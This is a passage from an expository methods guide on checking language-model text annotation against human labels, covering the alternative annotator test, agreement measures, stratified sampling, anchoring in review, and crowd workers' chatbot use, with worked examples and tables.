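They recommend a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The margin is largest for experts because replacing them saves the most money. They find that 50 to 100 items are usually enough, and the t-test needs at least 30.

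### An example with three annotators

Suppose three people, A, B and C, each label the same 100 emails as urgent or not urgent. All three agree on 78 emails. A disagrees with the other two on 12, B on 8 and C on 2. A language model labels the same emails and matches the majority on all 22 disputed ones, but it differs from all three people on 7 of the 78 they agree on.

If we leave out A, the model is closer to B and C on the 12 emails where A was the odd one out. A is closer to them on the 7 emails where the model differed from everyone, and the remaining 81 are ties. With a margin of 0.1, the three tests give the following results.

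| Annotator left out | Model closer | Person closer | d̄ | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 7 | −0.05 | −3.45 | 0.0004 |
| B | 8 | 7 | −0.01 | −2.83 | 0.003 |
| C | 2 | 7 | 0.05 | −1.68 | 0.048 |

All three p-values are below 0.05, but after the correction the largest has to be below about 0.027. C's p-value is the largest and misses that threshold, so the model does not beat C. It does beat A and B, so ω is two thirds and the model passes.

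The result depends heavily on the margin. With no margin the model beats nobody, even though it matched the majority on 93 emails, compared with 88 for A and 92 for B. With a margin of 0.2 it beats all three. The same thing happened with real data when Calderon and colleagues varied the margin for four models. Nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset above 0.3, and nearly every model failed below 0.05. They say that researchers may choose any margin they can justify, so a reader needs to know the margin to interpret a pass.

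### Which models passed

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. The last two could not process images, so only the other four labelled the two image datasets. The table gives the results for a plain prompt without examples.

| Dataset | Task | Annotators | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
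| WAX | Name the relation between two associated words | 8 crowd workers | 2 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A | Label sentiment about food, service, noise and ambience in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-S | Give the star rating of a restaurant review | 10 crowd workers | 6 of 6 |
| KiloGram | Describe abstract shapes in words | 50 crowd workers | 1 of 4 |
| Framing | Answer yes/no questions about climate articles | 4 trained annotators | 5 of 6 |
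| 10K Prompts | Rate the quality of prompts | 13 trained annotators | 2 of 6 |
| Lesion | Score features of skin lesions in photographs | 6 trained annotators | 2 of 4 |
| LGBTeen | Judge the emotional support in replies to queer youth | 4 experts | 2 of 6 |
| MT-Bench | Choose the better of two chatbot conversations | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| SummEval | Rate machine-written summaries | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |

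That makes 25 passes out of 56. Within a dataset, the result could also depend on which feature the annotators were judging. On the skin lesions, all the models passed for colour features, such as a bluish glow, but struggled with shape features, such as an irregular border. On the replies to queer youth, all the models passed for sensitivity and all failed on four of the other nine questions. A project that needs several labels should therefore test the model on each one separately.

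Calderon and colleagues then tried three other methods on five of the datasets: including four labelled examples in the prompt, asking the model to reason step by step, and taking a majority vote across models and prompts. They repeatedly drew three annotators and 100 items at random, since few researchers would label thousands of items just to run the test. Adding examples helped most, but the effect varied between models. On LGBTeen, it raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's average winning rate from 0.02 to 0.61 and lowered GPT-4o's from 0.55 to 0.03. Step-by-step reasoning made results worse in 45% of cases. With examples, two models reached a winning rate above 0.5 on SummEval, so Calderon and colleagues report that at least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets.

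A model can also fail the test just because the sample is too small. On the full LGBTeen dataset, GPT-4o-mini beat three of the four experts, but with three experts and 100 items, its average winning rate was 0.10.

### What a pass shows

A model that passes gives labels about as close to the group's shared view as a typical member's labels are, after an allowance for cost. This result is useful to a project that would otherwise hire another annotator from the same pool, but it doesn't show that the people in the pool were good annotators.

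The same model can pass or fail depending on which annotators it is compared with. In the email example, the model differed from all three people on seven emails. If all three annotators had been as careful as C, each the odd one out on only two emails, the model's winning rate with those same seven differences would have been 0. If all three had been like A, it would have been 1.

Simulations by Calderon and colleagues confirm this. When the model was much more accurate than the people, it passed even with no margin. They warn that a researcher could deliberately hire weak annotators so that a model passes, and they advise reporting how well the annotators agreed, using a smaller margin when agreement is low, and publishing the labels. Their own results fit this pattern. Models passed 14 of 22 times against crowd workers, 9 of 16 against trained annotators and only 2 of 18 against experts,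 even though the margin was largest for experts. The tasks also differed, so expertise may not fully explain the gap.

Gilardi and colleagues' comparison has the same weakness, because their crowd workers agreed with each other on only 56% of texts. Its design resembles a version of Calderon and colleagues' test for projects with a single expert, which compares how well the model and some non-experts match the expert's labels. If the non-experts are careless, the model will look good, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can't fully prevent this.

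Rare categories cause a different problem. Suppose three annotators agree perfectly that 5 of 100 emails are urgent, and a model never marks anything urgent. Each annotator matches the other two better than the model does on the 5 urgent emails and ties with the model on the other 95. With a margin of 0.1, t is −2.28 and p is about 0.012 for each annotator, so the model beats all three and passes the test, even though it found none of the urgent emails. Reporting the annotators' agreement would not reveal the problem, because they agree perfectly.

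Something similar happened on SummEval, where the experts gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency with the source article. Mistral 7B also gave the top score most of the time and passed the test on that question, while the other models gave it only about 30% of the time. But across all four questions in the dataset, Mistral's ratings had a correlation of just 0.12 with the experts'. Calderon and colleagues propose weighting the items so that every category counts equally. In the email example, the model would then score 0.5 while each person would score 1, so the model would fail. This weighted version is the one to use for a label such as "urgent".

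The test also doesn't measure whether the group is right. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible labeller, by their measure, always gives the majority's label (or the average, for numerical ratings). As with GPT-4.1's labels for the Enron emails, a flawless labeller can therefore score worse than one that repeats the mistakes in the reference labels. Even if the model in the email example were right on all seven emails where it differed from A, B and C, perhaps because all three overlooked the same kind of deadline, it would still rank below C.

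This matters more when untrained annotators tend to share a misconception than when the label is a matter of common understanding, such as whether a restaurant review is positive. Calderon and colleagues therefore recommend using experts wherever possible.

### Swapping the model into the group

In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) test substitution more literally. They compute Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, for a group of people, then replace each person's labels in turn with the model's and recompute it. They resample the items many times to see how much alpha varies. The model passes if the groups with and without it have equivalent alphas, within a set margin.

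The model passed on the film dataset MovieLens 100K, with a p-value of 0.004, but not on material from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, where p was 0.155. In this kind of test, a small p-value is evidence that the groups are equivalent, so He and colleagues could not establish equivalence on PolitiFact. This doesn't show that the model was worse than a person. A model can also fail because it labels more reliably than people do, which raises the group's agreement too much. Failing a model for this reason makes sense in a study meant to reproduce human variation, but not in one meant to produce accurate labels.

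Both tests need the same people to label all or many of the items, which rules out much crowdsourced data. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove this requirement. Their group includes all three inventors of the alternative annotator test. For each item they draw three human labels at random, whoever gave them, and swap one for the model's label. They then compare alpha for the mixed labels with alpha for the human ones, over several hundred resamples of the items. The margin depends on how much the people disagree:

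margin = 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

If the human alpha is 0.60, the mixed alpha is allowed to be up to 0.04 lower. The model passes if the mixed alpha plus this margin is higher than the human alpha in at least about 95% of the resamples.

Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models included Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, which are much newer than those in the original study. When asked to reason step by step, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). The pass rate rose to 47% when each model could use its best prompt, though trying several prompts also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. With their best prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17, no more than Gemma 3 12B, a small model with downloadable weights.

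The task still mattered more than the model. With step-by-step prompting, every model passed the test on the restaurant reviews, and none passed it on four of the other datasets. One of those four asked annotators to rate how lonely the writer of a text was. People agreed very well, with an alpha of 0.90, but replacing one of them with the best model cut alpha to 0.61. So strong agreement among people does not mean a model will do the task well.

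At the other extreme, people hardly agreed about which of two synthetic voices sounded more natural (alpha was 0.01). In simulations where the human alpha was below 0.05, a model that gave random labels passed between 62% and 92% of the time, because the people's labels were nearly random too. It never passed when the human alpha was above 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2.

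One of their datasets, CIFAR-10H, can be used to check whether models that pass are accurate. It consists of images that many people sorted into ten categories, and the original dataset supplies a correct answer for each image. People were right 94% of the time on average. Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and prompt, and nine were at least as accurate as the average person. Eight of those nine passed, and none of the other 36 did.

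This is good evidence for the test, but people nearly always label these images correctly, so the majority label is almost always correct and being close to the group is nearly the same as being right. Omar and colleagues also simulated people who tended to choose the same wrong label when they made mistakes. When the model did not share this tendency, the original alternative annotator test passed 18% of models that were less accurate than the people, while the new test passed 2%. But they acknowledge that no test of this kind can detect mistakes that the model and the people share.

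A group's shared view can also hide differences among its members. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, labeled by 123 annotators, four models passed the test against the whole group. Omar and colleagues repeated the test within 13 subgroups defined by age, education, gender and race, and only Gemma 3 12B passed in all 13. The other three narrowly failed among Latinx annotators. With 13 tests per model, some narrow failures are likely due to chance.

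For yes/no labels such as those in the Enron study, 100 items may be too few. In simulations with 200 items and four possible labels, the new test passed 98% of the models that were more accurate than the human annotators. With two possible labels, it passed only 82%.

### Cheap models and a jury of expensive ones

Models have improved a great deal since Gilardi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, February 2026) introduced the ContentBench benchmark to track how well low-cost models label text. The benchmark's first dataset has 1,000 short posts about academic research, in five categories: sincere praise, sincere criticism, sarcastic criticism, neutral questions and statements about procedure.

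Of the 59 models Haman tested, the best ten agreed with the reference labels on 97% to 99.8% of posts. Labelling 50,000 posts with one of them would cost about $1 to $5, compared with up to $150 at the price Gilardi and colleagues reported. On the half of the dataset with equal numbers of posts in each category, GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with the reference labels on 79.6% of posts. A 2023 study that found models too weak for this kind of labelling could well reach a different conclusion if repeated today.

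But the reference labels came from other models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts. Those two and Claude Opus 4.1 then labelled them, and Haman kept only the posts on which all three agreed. Haman checked every post and label for obvious mistakes, but with the label visible, and no independent annotators took part. The results therefore show that cheap models can reproduce the labels of expensive ones on clear cases, much as Argo reproduced GPT-4.1's. Seven of the ten best models came from Google or OpenAI, whose models wrote the posts and helped label them, so similarities in how each company's models write and interpret text may have raised the scores. Haman presents the figures as agreement with a documented procedure, says they do not show models to be as good as trained people, and plans to add datasets with human labels.

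Sarcastic criticism was by far the hardest category, with an average recall of 52% across all 59 models, compared with at least 93% for each of the other categories. One post praised a study's exceptional robustness, noting that its main result held up in every analysis, provided that participant 12 remained in the sample. Only 12 models labelled this as criticism, and the other 47 as sincere praise. Haman built a separate set of 500 sarcastic posts that GPT-3.5 Turbo had mislabelled. Several of the best models labelled all of them correctly, while Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, labelled 4% correctly.

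## News about the Federal Reserve: designing the human check

A comparison with human labels depends on which texts people label, what they can see while labeling and how researchers combine their answers. *Jawboning the Fed* (Baretti, Collodel and Zacché, 2026) describes these choices in more detail than most studies do. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sets short-term interest rates independently of elected politicians, but politicians often say publicly what they want it to do. The paper examines whether financial markets react to these statements.

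The study used 11,696 Reuters articles from 1988 to 2025 that mentioned politicians, the Fed and monetary policy. Three models with downloadable weights (Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek) processed the articles in three steps, and at least two of them had to agree at each step. The models first merged articles about the same event, which left 7,707 events. Next they picked out the 923 in which a US politician commented on the Fed. Finally they labelled each of these as dovish (the politician wants lower interest rates or other easier policy), hawkish (the politician wants tighter policy) or not relevant. They labelled 579 events dovish and 87 hawkish. Each additional dovish event on a given day was associated with a fall of about 0.009 percentage points in the interest rate traders expected for that month. Hawkish events had no detectable effect.

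To check the last step, three research assistants with economics degrees read 250 of the articles in full. Baretti and colleagues used the models' labels to choose the articles: 100 dovish, 75 hawkish and 75 not relevant. The assistants saw neither the models' labels nor each other's, and each read the articles in a different random order, for at most two hours a day. All three people and all three models labelled 224 of the articles, though one table gives the number as 225.

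### How far people and models agreed

| Comparison | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 67–68% | 0.49 |
| One person and one model | 63–75% | not reported |
| Two models | 82–84% | 0.74 |
| Majority of people and majority of models | 79% | 0.68 |

The first and third kappas are Fleiss' kappa, a version for three or more annotators. A person and a model agreed 69% of the time on average across the nine possible pairs, about as often as two people did. The people's majority label and the models' majority label agreed more often, partly because voting removes individual slips. The comparison of majorities also leaves out ten articles on which the three people gave three different labels, which were probably hard to label.

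The models agreed with each other most, but this doesn't make them more accurate than the people. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) points out that agreement among models does not imply that they are independent. Baretti and colleagues combined three models partly in the hope that their errors would be independent, but the table of counts suggests that many were not.

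| Majority of people | Models: dovish | Models: hawkish | Models: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dovish | 77 | 1 | 2 | 80 |
| Hawkish | 0 | 47 | 3 | 50 |
| Not relevant | 20 | 25 | 65 | 110 |

Human and model labels differed on whether there was any pressure, but almost never on its direction. The models labeled 45 of the 110 events that people considered irrelevant as showing pressure. If the people were right, at least two models chose the same wrong label each time.

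Baretti and colleagues argue that such false alarms add noise and so make the effect of dovish pressure look smaller than it is. (The section on 37 social science tasks covers when this kind of argument holds and how to correct an estimate with the human sample.) But false alarms also make the hawkish result harder to interpret. People judged 25 of the 73 hawkish labels irrelevant, so markets may have seemed not to react partly because many of these events were not pressure.

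### Choosing which texts to check

In a simple random sample, every text has the same chance of selection, so the sample's percentages directly estimate those of the corpus. But it includes few texts from rare categories. A random 250 of the 923 events would have included about 24 that the models labelled hawkish. A stratified sample divides the texts into groups and draws a chosen number from each. This let Baretti and colleagues check 75 of the 87 hawkish labels, which leaves little uncertainty about how people would judge the rest.

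A stratified sample doesn't resemble the corpus, though, so its raw percentages can be badly misleading. Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 emails as urgent, and people check 200 flagged and 200 unflagged ones. Flagged emails then make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the corpus.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Emails in the corpus | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Emails checked | 200 | 200 |
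| Urgent, according to people | 160 | 10 |
| Emails that each checked email represents | 5 | 45 |
| Estimated urgent emails in the corpus | 800 | 450 |

Precision is 160 / 200, or 80%, and needs no adjustment because it concerns only flagged emails. Recall does need adjustment, because each of the ten missed emails represents 45 in the corpus, while each correctly flagged one represents five. The corpus contains an estimated 1,250 urgent emails, of which the model found 800, so recall is 64%. Without weighting, it would be 160 / 170, or 94%. Weighting raises accuracy from 87.5% to 93.5%, because most of the corpus consists of unflagged emails that aren't urgent.

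When Baretti and colleagues reweighted their accuracy figure, it rose only from 78.8% to 81%. Reweighting matters more for hawkish recall. In the sample, the models found 47 of 50 hawkish events, or 94%, but they had set aside up to 257 events as not relevant, and people checked only 75 of those. Weighting the sample to account for this lowers recall to about 84%, and that estimate rests on only three missed events.

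No weighting can account for texts that had no chance of selection. Checking the last step can catch irrelevant events that the earlier steps let through, but it can't reveal pressure events among the 6,784 that the second step discarded. Baretti and colleagues are therefore only partly right that it also captures errors from earlier steps. If 1% of the discarded events were pressure events, the final dataset would be missing 68 events, about a tenth of its size. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its own evaluation, where a model judged only the papers that a search had retrieved, so measuring recall would require sampling papers outside those results. Including a few hundred of the discarded events would have made the check of the Fed data more useful.

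### How many texts to check

For a percentage p from a random sample of n texts, the approximate 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If we treat the 240 Fed articles as a random sample, 79% agreement has a margin of about 5 points, so the interval runs from 74% to 84%. Turning the formula round gives the sample size:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

If p is around 80%, a margin of 10 points takes 62 texts, a margin of 5 takes 246, and a margin of 3 takes 683. Halving the margin takes four times as many texts.

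Here n is the number of flagged texts for precision, and the number of texts that truly belong to the category for recall. If 2% of emails are urgent, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 20 urgent ones, so a recall of 80% has a margin of error of 18 points. Reducing it to 5 points would require labelling about 12,300 emails.

Stratifying reduces the work, but researchers still have to decide how to divide it between flagged and unflagged emails. In the example above, finding 10 urgent emails among 200 unflagged ones is compatible with a true rate from 2.7% to 9.0%. The model may therefore have missed between 250 and 800 urgent emails, so recall could be from 50% to 76%. Checking more flagged emails would barely narrow that range. If people instead checked 800 unflagged emails and again found 5% of them urgent, the range for recall would narrow to between 57% and 71%.

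If a check of n texts finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 / n. For example, finding no missed emails in a check of 200 unflagged ones means the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, or 135 missed emails among the 9,000.

### Raters and instructions

With one rater, researchers can't tell how much people disagree, and with two they have no majority when the raters differ. Three is a common compromise. If three people each answer a yes/no question correctly 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 90% of the time. Five people would raise this to 94%. But having three people rate 250 articles takes 750 judgements, enough to rate 750 articles once each.

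*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, used a design that takes less work. One expert labelled 320 responses, and a second labelled 100 of these without seeing the first expert's or the model's labels. Kappa for the outcome of the disagreement was 0.52 between the model and the first expert and 0.54 between the two experts, which suggests that the categories were hard to apply. The disadvantage of this design is that any mistake by the first expert counts as an error by the model.

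The raters should also be people whose judgement the labels are supposed to represent. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* distinguishes between imitating a domain expert, a particular group of annotators and a range of perspectives. Economics students are a sensible choice for judging whether a politician wants lower interest rates. Experts may not always be necessary. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compared three coders' labels with the original expert labels from three studies and found no evidence that the coders disagreed with the experts more than with each other. Each text had only one expert label, so the comparison couldn't show how much experts disagree among themselves.

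Baretti and colleagues gave their raters the same prompt and definitions as the models. This makes the comparison fair, since disagreements might otherwise only reflect different instructions. It also means the check can't detect a bad rule in the prompt. One rule is to treat criticism of the Fed during high inflation as hawkish when the politician's wishes are unclear. If that rule is wrong for some politicians, raters who follow it will make the same mistake as the models. To see whether the rules produce the intended labels, a few raters could label a small extra set from a plain description of political pressure, without the detailed rules.

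### Settling disagreements

Baretti and colleagues took the majority label and dropped the ten articles with a three-way split, saying they had no principled way to break the tie. Dropping hard cases usually makes a model look better, but the effect here is small. Agreement would be 75.6% if all ten were counted as model errors and 79.6% if all ten were counted as correct.

It can matter much more. *From Pre-labeling to Production* (Ferreira and Rocha, 2025) studied a Brazilian government platform where citizens propose policies. Gemma 3 12B had sorted about 10,000 proposals into 36 categories, and the developers used its labels as their reference for roughly six months. Three experts then labelled 200 of the proposals blind. At least two of them agreed on 159, and the model matched the majority on 80 of those, or 50%. If the other 41 proposals had also had a reference label, the model's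 accuracy on all 200 could have been anywhere from 40% to about 60%. Kappa was 0.81 between two of the experts, but only 0.34 and 0.32 between each of them and the third. When one expert differs this much from the others, researchers should find out whether that expert misunderstood the categories or noticed something the others missed.

Discussion can resolve such cases, but it should come after everyone has labelled alone. *Thomson* (2026) recommends this order, with discussion limited to the items that need it. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had a radiologist and two trainees grade 50 knee X-rays for arthritis independently and then settle their disagreements in a meeting. The meeting followed no fixed rule, so two X-rays with the same three initial grades could end up with different final grades. A majority vote is cruder, but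 anyone can reproduce it. If researchers keep the initial labels, readers can see how much the discussion changed them.

Whatever the rule, researchers should choose it before they see the results. One validation score in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) changed as the human check improved. It was 0.950 after a one-sided review of disagreements and 0.975 against a second annotator's labels alone. It fell to 0.900 after a third person, who saw neither the classifier's labels nor the annotators', settled the 15 disputed items out of 98 under a rule fixed in advance.

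### Keeping tuning texts out of the test

A prompt, like a codebook, can end up fitted to the texts used to revise it, so the final test needs other texts.

Choosing among finished prompts causes the same problem. Suppose ten prompts would each label 80% of emails correctly in the long run, and a researcher tests each on a sample of 200 emails. Each score will typically be off by about 3 points. If these errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 84% on average, although it is no better than the others. When all ten prompts are tested on the same 200 emails, they make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation is smaller but doesn't disappear.

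The remedy is to draw two samples at the start, use the first for every revision and use the second only once. Any examples quoted in the prompt have to come from the first sample. Near-copies have to go in the same sample, because a Reuters update may repeat most of an earlier article. Baretti and colleagues had already merged articles about the same event, which would make this split easier. An email thread should also go entirely into one sample.

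### Blind labelling and reviewing

Many projects skip blind annotation and ask people to correct the model's labels instead. *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (2026) built a "human-validated gold standard" of 120 chatbot responses this way. An automated labeller scored each response, and one person then reviewed the scores with instructions to judge independently. Such an instruction may not prevent anchoring, which is people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see.

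Langner, Eliasz and colleagues tried both methods in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025). Their model labelled Polish texts for 24 emotions and other qualities, such as irony and offensiveness. Two annotators first corrected its labels on 40 texts, and agreed with the model and with each other between 70% and 80% of the time. When they labelled without seeing the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer. The researchers therefore went back to correcting the model's labels for another 160 texts.

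That may be a sensible way to get cheap, corrected labels, but two people and 40 texts are too few to rule out substantial anchoring. Each annotator agreed more with the model (0.82 and 0.80, on a measure equivalent to F1) than with the other annotator (0.79). Anchoring would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if the model's judgements happened to fall between theirs.

A much larger experiment found strong anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) used 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. Crowd workers chose which of 20 themes each excerpt contained, with five workers per excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some workers saw only the excerpt, while others also saw themes suggested by a model.

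| | Labelled blind | Labelled with the model's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's F1 against the workers' labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1's F1 against the workers' labels | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Each model scored 0.79 when workers had seen its own suggestions, but the two models' labels matched each other with an F1 of only 0.62. Reviewing therefore made both models look good even though they often disagreed. Workers also applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts when they labelled without suggestions and to 19 when they saw GPT-4's, a difference that would change a health department's picture of why people got vaccinated.

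Reviewing didn't save time here either. Workers took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although those who saw suggestions also had to rate them. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident in their answers. Schroeder and colleagues had no expert labels for comparison, so they can't say whether the reviewed labels were better or worse. But a score based on the reviewed labels doesn't measure how well the model matches people's independent judgement.

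Anchoring may do less harm when questions have more definite answers. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023), annotators marked the grammatical structure of sentences, either from scratch or by correcting a program's output. Working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long and gave no better results. The corrected annotations were more consistent, which the paper attributes to the program's influence on the annotators.

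Even when questions have definite answers, reviewers catch some errors much more easily than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. The researchers had planted errors and told participants that the figures came from an AI. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required applying the rules for what counted. Participants with favourable views of AI missed more errors, and offering a bonus to the most accurate participants made no difference. Every participant saw suggested figures, so people may have missed some errors because the rules were hard to apply rather than because the suggestions anchored them. Still, a model that misreads a codebook makes the kind of error that these reviewers usually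 missed.

A compromise is to have people record their own label first, then show them the model's and have them answer again. Baltay and colleagues did this with 51 high-school students who looked for arthritis in the knee X-rays. Researchers can use the first answers to test the model and the second to see how people respond to its advice.

Their study also shows that old human labels may not be an independent standard. The AI had learned from the same public labels that the researchers first used to score the students, so it could have picked up errors in them. The students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with AI help when measured against those labels. It rose from 78.4% to 80.8% when measured against the radiology panel's answers on the 27 X-rays the panel could classify clearly, but that increase could be due to chance. The smaller number of X-rays partly explains the uncertainty.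 The panel also wasn't an obviously better standard, since its members' initial agreement on the yes/no question was low (kappa 0.38).

Blinding can also fail if the raters' files include the model's labels. In *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026), raters checked all 82 outputs that an automated detector had flagged and 100 others, and the researchers withheld every file that contained the detector's verdicts. Hegghammer (2026), in *Offline HTML for human validation*, suggests having a coding agent build a web page that works offline, shows one text at a time beside the category definitions and exports the answers as a spreadsheet. The page needs only the texts and an identifier for each, so the model's labels can stay in a separate file until the raters have finished.

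### Raters who use language models

Blind labels are no use as a check if the rater gets them from a chatbot. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers about studies in which crowd workers write answers in their own words. Of the 100 researchers with experience of such studies, 44 had noticed responses written by language models. The paper also cites earlier estimates that 30% to 40% of crowd workers use models to produce text. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents admitted using generative AI for parts of it.

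These figures are for written answers. Workers may have less reason to use a chatbot when they only have to click a label, but chatbot use would also be harder to detect. The researchers recognised model-written answers mostly by their style, which can't be done with a click on "hawkish". Unusually fast answers are still a warning sign, though careless workers can be fast too.

Copied labels make a model look better than it is. Suppose workers match the model on 70% of emails when they judge for themselves, but copy 30% of all labels from that model. Measured agreement rises to 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 100% = 79%. The workers will also agree more with each other, so high agreement between them doesn't rule out copying.

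Common precautions against chatbot use include warnings, attention checks and disabling copy and paste, but Velutharambath and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether warnings work and that a determined worker can get around technical barriers. Ferreira and Rocha forbade their experts to use automated tools. Baretti and colleagues told their assistants that they valued independent judgement more than speed, and put no time pressure on them. This approach at least removes one reason to use a chatbot, and it is easier to arrange with three assistants than with hundreds of anonymous workers paid per task.

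## Evaluative language: categories on which people disagree

Raters who work alone, take their time and use no chatbot can still disagree, because some categories allow more than one reasonable answer. Linguists who study how speakers express feelings and opinions are familiar with this problem. Many use Appraisal theory, James Martin and Peter White's 2005 framework, which divides attitudes into three categories.

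| Category | What the sentence does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Affect | Expresses an emotion | "The concert made me really happy." |
| Judgement | Evaluates a person's behaviour or character | "She was very unfair to her team." |
| Appreciation | Evaluates a thing, performance or event | "The room is beautiful." |

These examples are easy to categorize, but many sentences fit two categories. For example, "It was a brave speech" evaluates a speech with a word that people normally use for a person.

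### Students, a senior researcher and three models

In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) tested the categories on transcripts of TED talks. Twenty-four linguistics undergraduates learned the theory over a semester and labelled 22 talks from 11 subject areas, with two students per talk. They first decided whether each sentence was evaluative and, if so, then chose one or more categories for it. A senior researcher then labelled 20 random sentences from each talk, 440 in all, to serve as the ground truth. Three models with downloadable weights followed the same two steps.

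The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, averaged over the subject areas.

| Who labelled | Evaluative or not | Affect | Judgement | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two students | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Two students and the senior researcher | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Qwen and the senior researcher | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama and the senior researcher | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
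| Mistral and the senior researcher | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The second row pools three people, so it isn't directly comparable with the rows below it. If each of its figures is roughly the average for the three pairs, a student and the senior researcher agreed at about 0.26 on whether a sentence was evaluative and about 0.15 on judgement. The models agreed with the senior researcher more than the students did on all three categories. On whether a sentence was evaluative, the difference was small, and the students agreed with each other more than any model agreed with the senior researcher.

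The models had one advantage, because Imamovic and colleagues tried three prompts for the categories and kept the one whose labels best matched the senior researcher's on a separate set of sentences. The chosen prompt, as printed in the appendix, names the categories without defining them, so the models relied on what they had learned about Appraisal theory in training. They overused the affect label. They found 84% to 90% of the affect sentences but only 16% to 22% of the judgement sentences, many of which they labelled as affect.

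None of these alphas is high, and the researchers consider neither the students' labels nor the models' reliable enough to train a classifier. Their data also can't support their claim that the models performed at a level comparable to a senior researcher's, because only one senior researcher took part and the study couldn't measure how well two experts would agree.

All the annotators, including the senior researcher, were non-native speakers of English. Most of the students were native speakers of German, and the researchers think that weak English explains some of the disagreement. They argue that the comparison with models is still fair because models also learn from text by non-native speakers. But even if the comparison is fair, the senior researcher's labels may not match what a native-speaking audience would hear in a talk, which matters for a category that depends on nuance.

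### Careless work, a vague codebook and real differences

One speaker recalled, "And I remember we got really badly lost." One student marked this as evaluative and the other did not. The researchers consider "badly" an explicit evaluation and suspect that the second student was tired or distracted. If so, the disagreement was a slip that the student would probably correct on a second reading.

Other disagreements came from the codebook. Students had to label the overall meaning of a sentence, but the codebook did not specify whether to label what the words state, what they imply, or both. In one sentence, a speaker says that biologists get "furious" at a remark because there is "absolutely" no evidence yet of life beyond Earth. One student chose affect, and the other chose judgement and appreciation. Imamovic and colleagues conclude that each student missed half of the sentence. But they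 had also told the students to label only the speaker's own feelings. Accepting affect here breaks that rule, because the biologists are the ones who are furious, so the students could hardly be expected to apply it consistently.

A third kind of disagreement remains even when people pay attention and understand the rules. The senior researcher and one student read "We have knowledge" as praise, while the other student read it as a statement of fact. Barbara Plank introduced the term "human label variation" for such differences in 2022. The second student may also have been tired, as the researchers suggest, but a single round of labels can't show which explanation is right.

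The simplest test is to have the same people relabel some items weeks later, without seeing their first answers. Real differences of view are more likely than slips to persist. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators also explain each label and later judge whether the explanations make sense. A label counts as an error if the person who gave it no longer accepts their own explanation.

Researchers can test whether a codebook is contributing to disagreement by clarifying a rule and having people label new texts. If agreement rises, as it did when Nakamura and colleagues clarified a codebook, the old wording was probably part of the problem. But a stricter rule can also raise agreement by making people ignore a real difference in how they read a text. If the Appraisal codebook limited evaluative labels to explicit wording, both students would have to mark "We have knowledge" as non-evaluative,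 even though one of them read it as praise.

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) use a statistical model to distinguish three sources of disagreement, which are items that are hard for everyone, annotators who are consistently strict, and pairs of annotators who tend to see things the same way. They applied it to data from *VariErr NLI*, in which four people judged whether one sentence follows from another and reviewed everyone's explanations two months later. Reviewers typically had about a 90% chance of accepting a label and its explanation, so they often accepted labels they had not chosen themselves.

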